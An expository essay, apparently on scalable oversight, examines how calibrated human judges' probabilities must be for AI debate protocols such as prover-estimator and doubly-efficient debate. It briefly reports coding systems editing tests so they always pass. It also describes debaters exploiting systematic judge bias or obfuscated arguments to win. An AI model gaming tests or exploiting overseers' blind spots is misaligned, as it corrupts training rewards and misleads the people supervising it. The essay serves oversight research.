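# Calibration of Human Probability Estimates on the Subclaims of an Argument

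## What calibration means and why debate asks judges for probabilities

A person is well calibrated when the probabilities they assign to statements match how often those statements prove true. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about seven in ten of those days. Calibration is an old idea in the study of judgment, and it now has a use in artificial intelligence. Some researchers want to train AI systems through debate, in which two systems argue, break the argument into small statements, and have a person judge one or a few of them. Whether this training rewards true answers depends partly on how well people judge the small statements and whether they can tell when their own judgment is unreliable.

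### Supervising work that nobody can check in full

Developers train AI systems by rewarding good output, so they need a way to tell good output from bad. A computer can check a sum or a program with thorough tests, but a person has to judge much other work, which may be too long or too specialised for any one person to check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. The agent makes many choices that could reasonably have been different, and it has to respect rules that aren't in its instructions, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the finished project hard to judge. Mistaken rewards can also do lasting harm. In slightly misconfigured training environments, coding systems have learned to edit the tests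 so that they always pass, and in some cases the dishonesty spread to work unrelated to code. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of keeping rewards accurate when a task is too hard for the person giving the reward to judge.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judge picks the winner, and the verdict becomes the reward. The hope is that when both sides play as well as possible, the most convincing argument is also true and useful. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) labels this a hypothesis. A judge may be able to follow an argument they could never have produced.

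Much of the expected gain comes from dividing the argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a large set of changes to a computer program. One debater wrote the changes, and the other, the critic, looks for faults. The critic says that a certain function returns a wrong value, the first debater traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step. After a few more exchanges, the whole dispute depends on which version of a software library the company is running. A judge can look that up without understanding the program.

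Evidence in medicine divides less neatly, as in a medical example from the same paper, which I will use from here on. The claim is that a drug works, and everyone agrees to accept it if a majority of the published studies support it. Say there are 99 studies, and the first debater asserts that 66 of them do. Each of the 66 gives a subclaim, a smaller statement on which the larger claim rests: this study is sound, and it shows that the drug works. If the claim about the drug is false, at most 49 studies really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 subclaims are wrong, and an opponent who picks one at random has about one chance in four of hitting a wrong one. Li and colleagues make the same calculation for published papers in general. The debaters can then divide the chosen subclaim further, asking for example whether chance alone decided which patients got the drug and whether enough of them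 stayed to the end, until they reach a statement that a person can settle by reading a page.

Debate needs probabilities because judges can't expect a reliable yes or no on every subclaim, as experiments with human debaters at OpenAI showed. Beth Barnes had people argue over physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answer. Irving recalled in a 2026 interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours that one winning strategy for the liar was to make a long, plausible argument with a flaw that neither debater could find. The honest debater could only say that something was wrong somewhere, and the liar could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point to. This became known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

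Probabilities let the honest debater express doubt about an argument without identifying the error. If one step in twenty is false and nobody can tell which, the debater can give each step a 5% chance of error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues based their protocol, prover-estimator debate, on this idea. One AI system, the prover, divides the claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. In the last round, human judgment is the standard for whether the estimator's final probability is too high or too low.

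In the published protocol, a machine states the probabilities and the person answers yes or no. The mathematics replaces that person with a human oracle, which the protocol can question but not inspect. The oracle's answers to bottom-level questions are assumed to be correct. A real judge may be less certain. Someone who has read the page on patient dropouts may think it 80% likely that the study is sound, but a bare "yes" does not record the remaining doubt. If the judge stated a probability instead, the people running the training could give less weight to a verdict the judge barely believes. This would help only if the judge's probabilities match how often such claims turn out to be true.

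### Calibration

A judge is calibrated if, among all the statements to which he or she gives probability *p*, a share *p* is true. Let *Y* be 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, and let *S* be the probability that the judge states. Calibration then means

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *p*) = *p*, for every value *p* that the judge uses.

Suppose a judge reads ten subclaims about ten drug studies and gives each a probability of 0.8. If eight are true, the estimates match the results. If six are true, the judge was overconfident by 0.2, and if all ten are true, the judge was too cautious. But ten is a small sample. If the subclaims are independent, a perfectly calibrated judge would still see six or fewer come out true about one time in eight by chance. With a hundred subclaims, chance would be a much less likely explanation for only sixty being true.

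A single case therefore cannot show that a judge is poorly calibrated. A judge who gave 0.8 to a subclaim that proved false may be perfectly calibrated, since one in five of the subclaims given 0.8 should be false. Good calibration also does not make a judge useful. If half of all subclaims are true, a judge who always answers 0.5 is calibrated but does not help anyone tell which ones are true. Resolution, the degree to which a judge's probabilities separate true subclaims from false ones, is a different property and needs its own measure.

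The definition also leaves open which statements to count. This matters a great deal in debate because the debaters influence which subclaims reach the judge. A judge who gives 0.8 to a hundred subclaims, of which eighty are true, is calibrated on that set. But if a debater can tell which twenty are false and steers every debate to one of them, the same judge will give 0.8 to a false subclaim every time.

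People may go wrong on only a small fraction of the questions they ordinarily meet, while trained debaters send them questions mostly from that fraction. Irving (2025) makes this point about human error in general in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. So a study that finds people well calibrated on quiz questions, for example, gives weak assurance about debate. A better test uses the subclaims that debaters bring to the judge after they have learned to win. Irving notes that researchers can at least collect those by watching trained debaters.

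### Truth, agreement and confidence

People discussing human judgment in debate can easily confuse the chance that a subclaim is true, the share of judges who accept it, and the confidence that one judge expresses in it.

Suppose a hundred judges read a summary of study 17, and 70 of them say yes to the subclaim that the study is sound and shows that the drug works. Every judge is 90% sure of their answer. Study 17 is a small trial that the manufacturer paid for, and only half of the subclaims about trials of that kind are true, so the chance of truth is 0.5. The response frequency, meaning the share of judges who say yes, is 0.7. The stated probability that the subclaim is true is 0.9 from each judge who said yes and 0.1 from each who said no. The average stated probability is 0.66, which is close to the response frequency but well above the chance of truth.

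(Study 17 itself is either sound or not. The 0.5 describes the class of trials to which it belongs, and somebody who knew more about it could place it in a narrower class with a different figure.)

If the judges split 70 to 30 in favor of yes on every trial in the class, and yes is correct in half of the trials, they are right half the time while feeling 90% sure. More judges would not help, because a thousand of them would estimate the 70% more precisely, but their majority would still answer yes on every trial and be wrong on half of them.

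Irving's 2025 post allows for this by modelling the human oracle as a distribution over answers, which for a yes-or-no question is a response frequency. If 70% of people say yes to a true subclaim, the other 30% of answers are noise, which asking enough people removes. If the subclaim is false, the error is systematic, and the only way to avoid it is to reach the conclusion through other questions that people do not get wrong.

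Some versions of debate measure response frequency by design. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses one in which a debater states the probability of the next step in a computation and an opponent may dispute it. Where the step is a human answer, asking the oracle repeatedly settles the dispute. Under this rule, a debater who says 0.7 about study 17 is correct, and one who says 0.5 should expect to lose, even though 0.5 is the better estimate of the truth. This is not a problem when the question is whether readers will find a letter rude, because the share who say so is most of the answer, but it is a problem when the question is whether a drug works, which does not depend on how many people think it does.

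As training makes AI systems better at winning human approval, a high approval rate may also become weaker evidence that their work is correct. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which considers AI agents that do safety research, argues that the mistakes left after optimisation are mostly the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Calls for experiments on human judges

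In 2019, Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, asked whether people are good enough at judging debates, and said that only experiments could tell. They guessed that debate corrects a judge's biases if the judge's ability is above some threshold, and makes them worse if it is below. They did not know which side of the threshold people fall on.

Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Brief training in probability improved forecasters in general, and the benefit was still visible one to two years later. These results gave Irving and Askell some hope that a similar programme could find or train "superjudges".

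The experiments they proposed used people in all three roles because the language models of 2019 could not hold a debate. Models now can, but the judge in these proposals is still human, and the uncertainty about the judge remains. A harder problem also remains, which is that debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth, yet an experimenter needs the true answer to score anybody. They suggested starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. They also described an informal trial about quantum computing, as an illustration rather than as data, in which the form for judges already asked how confident each one was before reading the debate and again at the end.

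The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body where Irving later served as chief scientist, has since turned parts of this call into a list of open problems. *Cognitive Science*, a page of AISI's research agenda, lists the question of whether weighting human ratings by the rater's confidence would improve training. It suggests two ways to do this. The first gives less weight to a judge's less confident choices, which can work even if the judge is consistently overconfident, as long as they are more confident when right than when wrong. The second gives less weight to poorly calibrated judges, which requires measuring their calibration first, again using subclaims with known answers.

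On the same page, UK AISI calls for a trial of prover-estimator debate with human participants, noting that nobody had tested the protocol empirically. It also calls for experiments on how small input changes affect such protocols when people take part, and it knew of no earlier work on that question.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested the protocol without human participants. They used small language models as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions, and larger language models in place of the human judge because any competent reader could answer such questions. The debaters settled into degenerate strategies and did not become more truthful. This result is evidence about whether today's training methods can produce the behaviour the theory predicts, but it doesn't show how human judges would do in the last round. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*,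 a 2026 workshop proposal, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues still list what human feedback signals measure among their urgent questions.

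## How judges' probabilities enter two debate protocols

Two published debate protocols rely on probabilities, but in both, an AI system states them and people only answer yes or no. Whether a judge's calibration matters depends on how the human answers affect the rewards and on what the proofs assume about those answers.

### Testing a stated probability by asking many people

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, treat human judgment as a stochastic oracle, one with a fixed response frequency (the chance of a yes) for each question. The task is a long plan in ordinary language, and some of its steps call for a human judgment. Debater A claims that the plan, carried out faithfully, would end in a yes at least two times in three. Debater B disputes this. They go through the plan one step at a time:

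1. A states the probability that the step comes out as a yes, given the earlier steps on which it depends.
2. A and B each supply a random number. The two numbers together decide whether the step counts as a yes or a no, with the probability that A stated, and neither debater can rig the draw alone.
3. B lets the step stand or stops the debate.
4. If B stops the debate, the verifier puts that step's question to people many times and works out the share of yes answers. A loses if this share differs from the stated probability by 1/(4*d*) or more, and wins otherwise.
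5. If B never stops the debate, the result of the last step is the verdict.

People therefore judge at most one step, however long the plan is.

The number *d* sets how strict the check is. It has to be strict because small misstatements can build up over many steps, and how far they build up depends on the plan. Let *M* be the plan, *O* the real human oracle, and *O′* any other oracle. The plan is *K*-Lipschitz at *O* if, for every input,

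|Pr(*M* ends in yes with *O*) − Pr(*M* ends in yes with *O′*)| < *K* × (the largest gap between *O* and *O′* in the chance of a yes to any one question).

A plan with *K* = 1 does not magnify errors. If each answer's probability shifts by at most 0.01, the chance of a final yes also shifts by at most 0.01. But a plan that needs forty separate yes answers can have a *K* of about forty.

The protocol sets *d* to 150*K*, rounded up. With high probability, any misstatement that neither B nor the verifier catches is smaller than 1/*d*, so together these misstatements change the final result by less than *K*/*d*, which is at most 1/150. The verifier collects 192*d*² log 100 answers, which by the bound in the proof is enough to put the observed share within 1/(8*d*) of the true one at least 98% of the time. With these settings, A wins at least three times in five when the claim is true and at most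 two times in five when it is false. Repeating the debate widens this gap.

With *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, or about a sixth of a percentage point. The verifier then needs about 20 million answers (192 × 150² × ln 100) to settle one disputed step. This number grows with the square of *K*, so *K* = 10 requires about 2 billion.

These figures are constants that make a proof work and need not be read as the number of answers to collect in practice. The bound behind them is loose, since the usual normal approximation gives the same precision with about 2 million answers. The authors also checked the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, using different constants, and advise readers in doubt to trust the Lean constants. According to the project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version applies the Lipschitz condition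 to one input at a time, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

The paper's example is a review of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to search the literature, exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and then run the statistics. A carries out this plan and excludes one study as flawed. The protocol requires A to state how likely a person is to call the study clearly flawed, and A says 3/4. B thinks the study is fine and stops the debate. Human raters then judge whether the study is clearly flawed, and A wins if the share who say it is comes close enough to 3/4.

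So A has to predict the share of raters who agree, as in study 17, and no rater states a probability. If the organisers tried to save money by asking a few raters for a probability instead of collecting millions of yes-or-no answers, they could change who wins. In study 17, the response frequency was 0.70 and the average stated probability was 0.66. The gap of 0.04 is 24 times the tolerance of 1/600, so a debater who said 0.70 would win if scored against the response frequency but lose if scored against the average stated probability.

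Calibration alone would not make the substitution safe. A judge might say 0.75 for two questions when everyone would answer yes to one and half of people would answer yes to the other. The judge's average is correct, but each estimate is off by 0.25. A single number can replace the samples only if it is close to the right value for that step.

### Rewards and stability in prover-estimator debate

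The second protocol, prover-estimator debate, deals with obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody has published an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the range of possible factors into intervals, and assert that each interval contains none. At least one of these assertions is false, but neither debater can tell which. In this protocol, the opponent only has to assign a reasonable amount of doubt to each assertion.

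This account follows the July 2026 version. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the six authors, found and fixed the error.

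The debate opens with the prover's answer to the main question and the estimator's probability for it. In each round the prover declares that the current probability is too low, too high or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim. A random draw from those probabilities then assigns every subclaim a provisional yes or no, and a rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, turns these into a provisional verdict on the claim. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round. In the last round the human oracle answers, and

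prover's reward = *A* × (*O* − *p*).

The prover receives *A*(*O* − *p*), and the estimator receives the same amount with the opposite sign. *A* is +1 if the prover called the estimate too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. *O* is the oracle's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and *p* is the estimator's probability. In the earlier case of one hidden error in twenty steps, the estimator gives each step 0.95, and the prover picks one and calls the estimate too low. The prover gains 0.05 if the oracle answers yes and loses 0.95 if it answers no, so the prover's payoff averages zero over many debates.

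Earlier rounds use the same formula with the provisional verdict in place of *O*, so they test whether the estimator's new probabilities agree with the old one. They count for less than later rounds because each round counts *ρ* times as much as the one before it, where *ρ* measures stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if errors of at most *ε* in the probabilities of its subclaims can change the probability of its conclusion by at most *ρ* × *ε*, whatever the pattern of errors.

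If 66 of the 99 studies in the drug example really support the drug, at least 17 of those 66 would have to be false to overturn the majority. If the estimator lowers the probability of every study by one percentage point, it can then lower the probability of the conclusion by at most 66/17 points, or just under four. For a majority vote in which exactly two-thirds of the answers are yes, Li and colleagues get *ρ* = 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, a single false one flips the result and *ρ* is 50. When a conclusion needs every one of *n* subclaims, as a mathematical proof does, *ρ* is *n*.

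An example shows why stability matters for the rewards. The claim about the drug is true, the debate divides it once before people come in, and *ρ* is 4. The estimator lies and gives the claim a probability of only 0.2. The prover earns an opening reward of 1/16 when a random draw from the estimator's probability matches the prover's answer, so the lie reduces the estimator's loss by 0.05 on average. If the estimator then gives the studies honest probabilities in the next round, they contradict its own 0.2, and it loses 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2. If it keeps its probabilities consistent instead, it must give at least one study less than 0.8, and it loses slightly more than 0.2 when the oracle confirms that study. Either way, it loses about four times what it saved by lying. If the conclusion had needed all 66 studies, the estimator could have reached 0.2 by lowering each study's probability by little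 more than one percentage point, and it would have lost very little in the last round.

The theorems turn this into two guarantees. Under completeness, which covers true answers, a prover that can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable way to divide the argument earns on average at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) against any estimator, where *d* is now the number of divisions. Under soundness, which covers false answers, for any fixed prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to at most 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin. If the prover's ability to answer and the stability of the argument each fail on at most 1% of questions, a prover trained close enough to equilibrium gives wrong answers on fewer than 5%.

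Soundness does not require stability. A prover with an unstable argument can lose even when the argument is correct, and the authors accept this as the safe way to fail. Soundness does depend on how much computation the estimator can do. The estimator needs about as much computation as the prover only if each division produces a small fixed number of subclaims, because the computation grows exponentially with that number. The 99 studies illustrate stability, but a real debate under these rules would first have to sort them into small groups.

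The proof shows that a small enough estimator exists, but nobody could run its procedure for constructing one, because each step needs the true answers. Training would have to find the estimator instead. The prover must be unable to distinguish the true answers from answers drawn at random using the estimator's probabilities. This property is closely related to calibration. Ordinary calibration concerns the whole set of subclaims, but here the probabilities must agree with the true answers within every group of subclaims the prover can pick out, so the prover gains nothing by steering the debate toward one group.

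The number of real questions that have stable arguments is unknown. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), an informal summary of the first version, explains that stable arguments exist wherever enough independent pieces of evidence support the claims that people judge. Beth Barnes, whose experiments had exposed obfuscated arguments, praised the technical work in a comment but did not think that the protocol solved the examples in her original post. She pointed out that the definition then in use excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but training on them needs on the order of *ρ*^*d* debates to get a useful signal, where *d* is the number of divisions. With three divisions, that is 64 debates when *ρ* is 4 and about 287,000 when *ρ* is 66.

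### What the proofs assume about human answers

In the 2023 protocol the oracle may be noisy, while in prover-estimator debate it gives one fixed answer to each question. Neither set of theorems covers an oracle that is wrong. A claim counts as true if a complete check of the argument, using the oracle's answers, would accept it, so it could actually be false if people answer the bottom-level questions incorrectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that human judgment is fallible, and listed an oracle that errs on some questions as an open problem.

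This kind of debate can work without stated probabilities. In the October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues, which handles the same class of problems, the second debater either shows that an argument is too sensitive or draws one of its subclaims at random, with weights set by the argument's structure. A person judges the last subclaim in the chain. A false answer loses with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d* on every question, whereas prover-estimator debate's guarantee holds only on average over questions.

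Without the estimator, the protocol depends more on the judge. With *ρ* = 4 and three divisions, the organisers need about 190 debates to catch a false answer with 95% probability. In the theory, a single loss proves that an answer is false, because an honest debater never loses before a perfect oracle. But if a judge wrongly rejects one true subclaim in a hundred, and the errors are independent, the chance of rejecting at least one of an honest debater's subclaims over 190 debates is about 85%.

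*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models a person who carries out the checks and may make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. Both rates have to be supplied for each application.

People need to give calibrated probabilities once a working version of a protocol departs from the published rules. One such departure is the shortcut in the stochastic protocol, where a single stated probability replaces many samples. Another is in Brown-Cohen and Irving's informal summary, where the judge, rather than a computer as in the paper, checks whether the estimator's new probabilities fit the old one.

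It is difficult to tell whether a conclusion's probability is consistent with those of its subclaims, even when the conclusion is decided by a majority vote of three studies. If each study has probability 0.9 of being correct and they are independent, the conclusion has probability 0.972. If the studies are either all correct or all wrong, it has probability 0.9, and other patterns of dependence allow anything from 0.85 to 1. A judge can't tell whether 0.95 for the conclusion is consistent without a view on how the studies depend on one another. One question in the summary is whether a judge given three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent.

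People might also act as the estimator, as they could in the trial with human participants that UK AISI wants. They would then need the stricter kind of calibration. The calibrated judge described earlier gives 0.8 to a hundred subclaims, of which eighty are true. A prover who knows which ones are true can pick one of them every time, say the estimate is too low, and gain 0.2.

### Judges who err in a predictable direction

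Even if everyone follows the published rules, the last round can train the estimator to copy human mistakes, because it compares the estimator's probabilities with human answers. Suppose that subclaims of a certain kind are true 95% of the time but judges say yes to them only 80% of the time, perhaps because the supporting studies use an unfamiliar method. If the estimator reports the correct 0.95, the prover can call it too high and gain −1 × (0.80 − 0.95) = 0.15 on average, which the estimator loses. If the estimator learns to report 0.80 instead, it loses nothing on average. Its probabilities then forecast the judges' answers, and the protocol reproduces the judges' error.

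Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can use the prover's average reward to tell whether training has succeeded. That reward would not reveal the problem, because it depends on the same human answers.

The judges' error on individual studies can grow or shrink by the time it reaches the conclusion. Suppose the prover's case for the drug rests on 66 studies of this kind, at least 50 of which must hold, and that the studies and the judges' errors are independent. At the true rate of 95%, the conclusion is almost certain. At the judges' rate of 80%, an estimator that keeps its probabilities consistent must give the conclusion a probability of about 0.85. If judges said yes only 70% of the time, that probability would fall to about 0.19, and the protocol would favour the wrong answer even though the studies settle the question.

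Calibrated judges could prevent this if the last round used their stated probabilities instead of a yes or no. If judges are calibrated on this kind of subclaim, their probabilities average 0.95, and the estimator does best by reporting 0.95. If the judges' probabilities averaged 0.80, the estimator would lose the same 0.15 as before. The calibration would again have to hold on the subclaims that the prover chooses to pursue.

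In a comment on the informal summary, Charlie Steiner raised a harder case, in which people rate claims with a positive tone as probable and claims with a negative tone as improbable. The estimator could try to predict these ratings, but they may be inconsistent with one another. Since the prover writes the subclaims and picks among them, it can catch the estimator either disagreeing with the judge or contradicting itself.

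Suppose judges say yes 80% of the time to "nine in ten patients stayed in the trial, which is enough" and 40% of the time to "one in ten patients left the trial, which is few enough". The estimator must commit to a probability that enough patients stayed before the prover chooses between these wordings. Its best choice is 0.6, which is 0.2 away from the judges' rate for either wording. It can then match the judges in the last round only by contradicting its earlier figure. At the stakes in the drug example, the estimator loses 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05 per debate to the prover, whether or not the main claim is true. An honest prover's guaranteed reward in a debate of that depth is 1/16, or about 0.06, so a prover can gain nearly as much from the judges' bias as from honesty.

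Irving's reply agreed that systematic bias is a big issue. He described debate as a faster version of a much larger evaluation in which people would judge every branch of the argument. If bias makes the full evaluation unsafe, debate is unsafe too, even if training works perfectly. He thought some protocols might still withstand some classes of systematic error. He was particularly worried about organisations that plan to use such methods to supervise AI systems doing safety research, because people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work. UK AISI lists other sources of systematic error in human ratings, including limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots.

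A month earlier, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving had proposed a way for a protocol to tolerate such errors, assuming that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions and that nobody knows which ones. Under the proposed rules, the opponent of a claim may replace the human answers to any set of questions, up to that fraction, with any other answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the first debater can win exactly when some argument survives every such replacement. Irving was less sure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power.

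The amount of protection depends on which questions the fraction is taken over. Over the 66 subclaims about the drug, the conclusion survives any 16 errors, about a quarter of the total. Over a million questions of the sort people ordinarily answer, an allowance of 1% lets the opponent overwrite 10,000 answers, enough to include the answer about every study of the drug. Wei Dai made the same objection in a comment, using questions about whether computer programs ever stop running. Any one program depends on a tiny fraction of all such questions, so an opponent who sees the program first can reject every answer that bears on it. Dai also asked how anyone could measure the fraction when many of the questions have no known answer.

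## Measuring calibration and resolution

When researchers know which subclaims are true, they can score a judge's probabilities in several ways. A judge can do well on one measure and badly on another.

Suppose 60 of 100 subclaims about drug studies are true. Judge A gives every subclaim a probability of 0.6. Judge B gives 0.9 to 50 of them, of which 40 are true, and 0.3 to the other 50, of which 20 are true. Judge A is perfectly calibrated and Judge B is not, but Judge B is more useful for finding false subclaims. Someone with time to check only 50 subclaims would find 30 of the 40 false ones by checking those that Judge B rated 0.3. With Judge A's answers, the same person would have to pick 50 at random and would find about 20.

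### Calibration curves and overconfidence

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes how to draw a calibration curve. The experimenter collects many probabilities for statements with known answers, sorts them into ranges such as 0.60 to 0.69, and plots the share of true statements in each range against the average stated probability. A calibrated judge's points fall on the diagonal. Judge A's curve is a single point on the diagonal. Judge B's curve has one point below it (0.9 stated, 0.8 true) and one above it (0.3 stated, 0.4 true), so Judge B's probabilities are too extreme in both directions. When people state their confidence in their own answers, typically about 60% of answers are correct at a stated 0.7 and about 75% at 0.9 (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980).

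How to read the curve depends on the form of the question. An experimenter can ask for the probability that absinthe is a precious stone, and the answer can be any number from 0 to 1. Alternatively, the experimenter can ask whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, and then how sure the person is of that choice, which gives a number from 0.5 to 1. A person who answers 0.05 to the first question is very confident, because that answer implies a 0.95 probability that absinthe is not a precious stone.

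The simplest summary is the over/underconfidence statistic:

overconfidence = average confidence in one's answers − share of answers that are correct.

Judge B in effect answers "true" to the first 50 subclaims with 90% confidence and is right on 80% of them, and answers "false" to the other 50 with 70% confidence and is right on 60%. Average confidence is 0.80 and the share correct is 0.70, so Judge B is overconfident by 0.10. Judge B's raw probabilities would hide this if averaged, because their mean of 0.6 equals the share of true subclaims. The estimates of 0.9 are 0.10 too high and the estimates of 0.3 are 0.10 too low, so the errors cancel.

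Researchers often pool many people's answers to get enough data, but one person's overconfidence can then cancel out another's caution. Lichtenstein and colleagues also warn against using only a few questions, since the set may happen to include too many deceptive ones, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score measures calibration and usefulness together. For *N* subclaims with stated probabilities *p* and outcomes *y* (1 if true, 0 if false),

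Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)².

Lower is better, and a judge gets the best expected score by stating the probability he or she believes. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts. For each probability *p*ₖ that the judge uses, let *n*ₖ be the number of subclaims that receive it and *t*ₖ the share of them that are true. Let *t* be the share of all subclaims that are true. Then

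Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty, where

- calibration error = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × (*p*ₖ − *t*ₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × (*t*ₖ − *t*)²
- base-rate uncertainty = *t* × (1 − *t*)

Judge B's calibration error is ½ × (0.9 − 0.8)² + ½ × (0.3 − 0.4)² = 0.01, and the resolution is ½ × (0.8 − 0.6)² + ½ × (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.04.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge B, corrected to 0.8 and 0.4 |
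|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The last column shows what the parts mean in practice, and *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert) works this out in general. Calibration error is how much correction would improve the judge's score (0.21 − 0.20). Resolution is how much better the corrected judge scores than someone who always states the base rate (0.24 − 0.20). Organisers with a record of Judge B's answers can make the correction themselves by reading 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.3 as 0.4. They can't improve Judge A's answers this way, because all hundred are 0.6 and any rule would convert them all to the same number.

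*The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments* (Baranski and Petrusic, 1994) notes that calibration error and resolution rarely exceed 0.10 in experiments on people. Calibration error is easier to interpret after taking its square root. For example, a calibration error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 0.1 between the stated probability and the share of claims that are true.

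*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution ignores direction. A judge who says 0 for every true subclaim and 1 for every false one has the highest possible resolution, even though the calibration error is also at its maximum of 1. Judges with equal resolution may also not be equally useful for a given task. Suppose Judge E gives 1.0 to 20 of the hundred subclaims, all of them true, and 0.5 to the other 80, of which 40 are true. Judge E's resolution is 0.04, the same as corrected Judge B's, and both are perfectly calibrated. If organisers accept only subclaims that are at least 95% likely, Judge E gives them 20 and Judge B gives them none. But if they want subclaims that are probably false, Judge B gives them 50 and Judge E gives them none.

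People's calibration and resolution can change separately. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. One group practised with an AI classifier that was right 94% of the time but gave cautious probabilities. When this group later worked alone, its calibration error had fallen from 0.063 to about 0.041, or from a typical gap of 25 percentage points to one of 20. Two other groups saw the same classifier's predictions in other forms, and their calibration hardly changed. The first group's resolution rose by 0.010, which was not statistically distinguishable from the change in the other two. When Baranski and Petrusic told people after each difficult perceptual judgment whether it was correct, resolution improved but calibration did not.

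### What each protocol rewards

Calibration alone is not enough for either protocol in the previous section. In the stochastic protocol, the debater also needs full resolution, because the probability given for a disputed step has to match the share of people who say yes to that step. Suppose everyone says yes to 60 of 100 steps and nobody says yes to the other 40. A debater who states 0.6 each time is perfectly calibrated against their answers, but is off by 0.4 or 0.6 on every step and loses whenever the opponent objects.

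In prover-estimator debate, the resolution the estimator needs depends on which subclaims the prover can tell apart. If the estimator answers like Judge A and the prover can sort the subclaims into the same two halves as Judge B, the prover can pick a subclaim from the half that is more often true, say that 0.6 is too low, and gain 0.2 on average. If the estimator instead answers like Judge B, who is worse calibrated than Judge A, the prover can say that 0.9 is too high, but it gains only 0.1.

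The order reverses if the prover can't sort the subclaims at all, which is the right result when an argument is obfuscated. The prover then can't beat Judge A's 0.6, but it still gains 0.1 from Judge B's probabilities, because it sees them and can learn that 0.9 is usually too high.

A human judge who always states the base rate would be a much bigger problem. Suppose the last round used Judge A's stated probability instead of a yes or no. Judge A would pass any test of calibration on these subclaims, but would give 0.6 to flawed and sound subclaims alike. The estimator could therefore say 0.6 every time and lose nothing in that round, and an honest prover who led the debate to a plainly true subclaim would earn nothing there.

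### Bins and small samples

If a form offers only eleven answers, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, each answer is its own group and Murphy's formulas apply directly. If judges move a slider, almost every probability is different, so the analyst has to sort them into bins. The choice of bins can change the result.

Wide bins can hide errors because overestimates and underestimates cancel. In an example from *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), half of the stated probabilities are 0.25 and half are 0.75, but the outcomes are fair coin flips, so every probability is off by 0.25. With a single bin, the average probability and the share of true outcomes are both 0.5, so the measured error is zero. Narrow bins avoid this, but each holds few judgments. According to *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026), once bins are narrow enough to reveal an error, using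 four times as many bins roughly halves the strength of the statistical signal.

Binned calibration error is also too high on average in small samples. Even if a judge is perfectly calibrated, the share of true subclaims in a bin will differ from the stated probability by chance, and squaring turns every difference into a positive error. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) calculate this bias for a perfectly calibrated source whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With *K* equal bins and *n* judgments, the expected error is about *K*/(6*n*). For ten bins and a hundred subclaims that is 0.017, more than Judge B's real error of 0.01. With a thousand subclaims it falls to 0.0017.

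Their alternative, rankECE, uses no bins. It sorts the judgments by stated probability, takes the error *y* − *p* of each, multiplies it by the error of the next one in the list, and adds up the products:

rankECE = (1/*n*) × Σ (*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)(*y*ᵢ₊₁ − *p*ᵢ₊₁).

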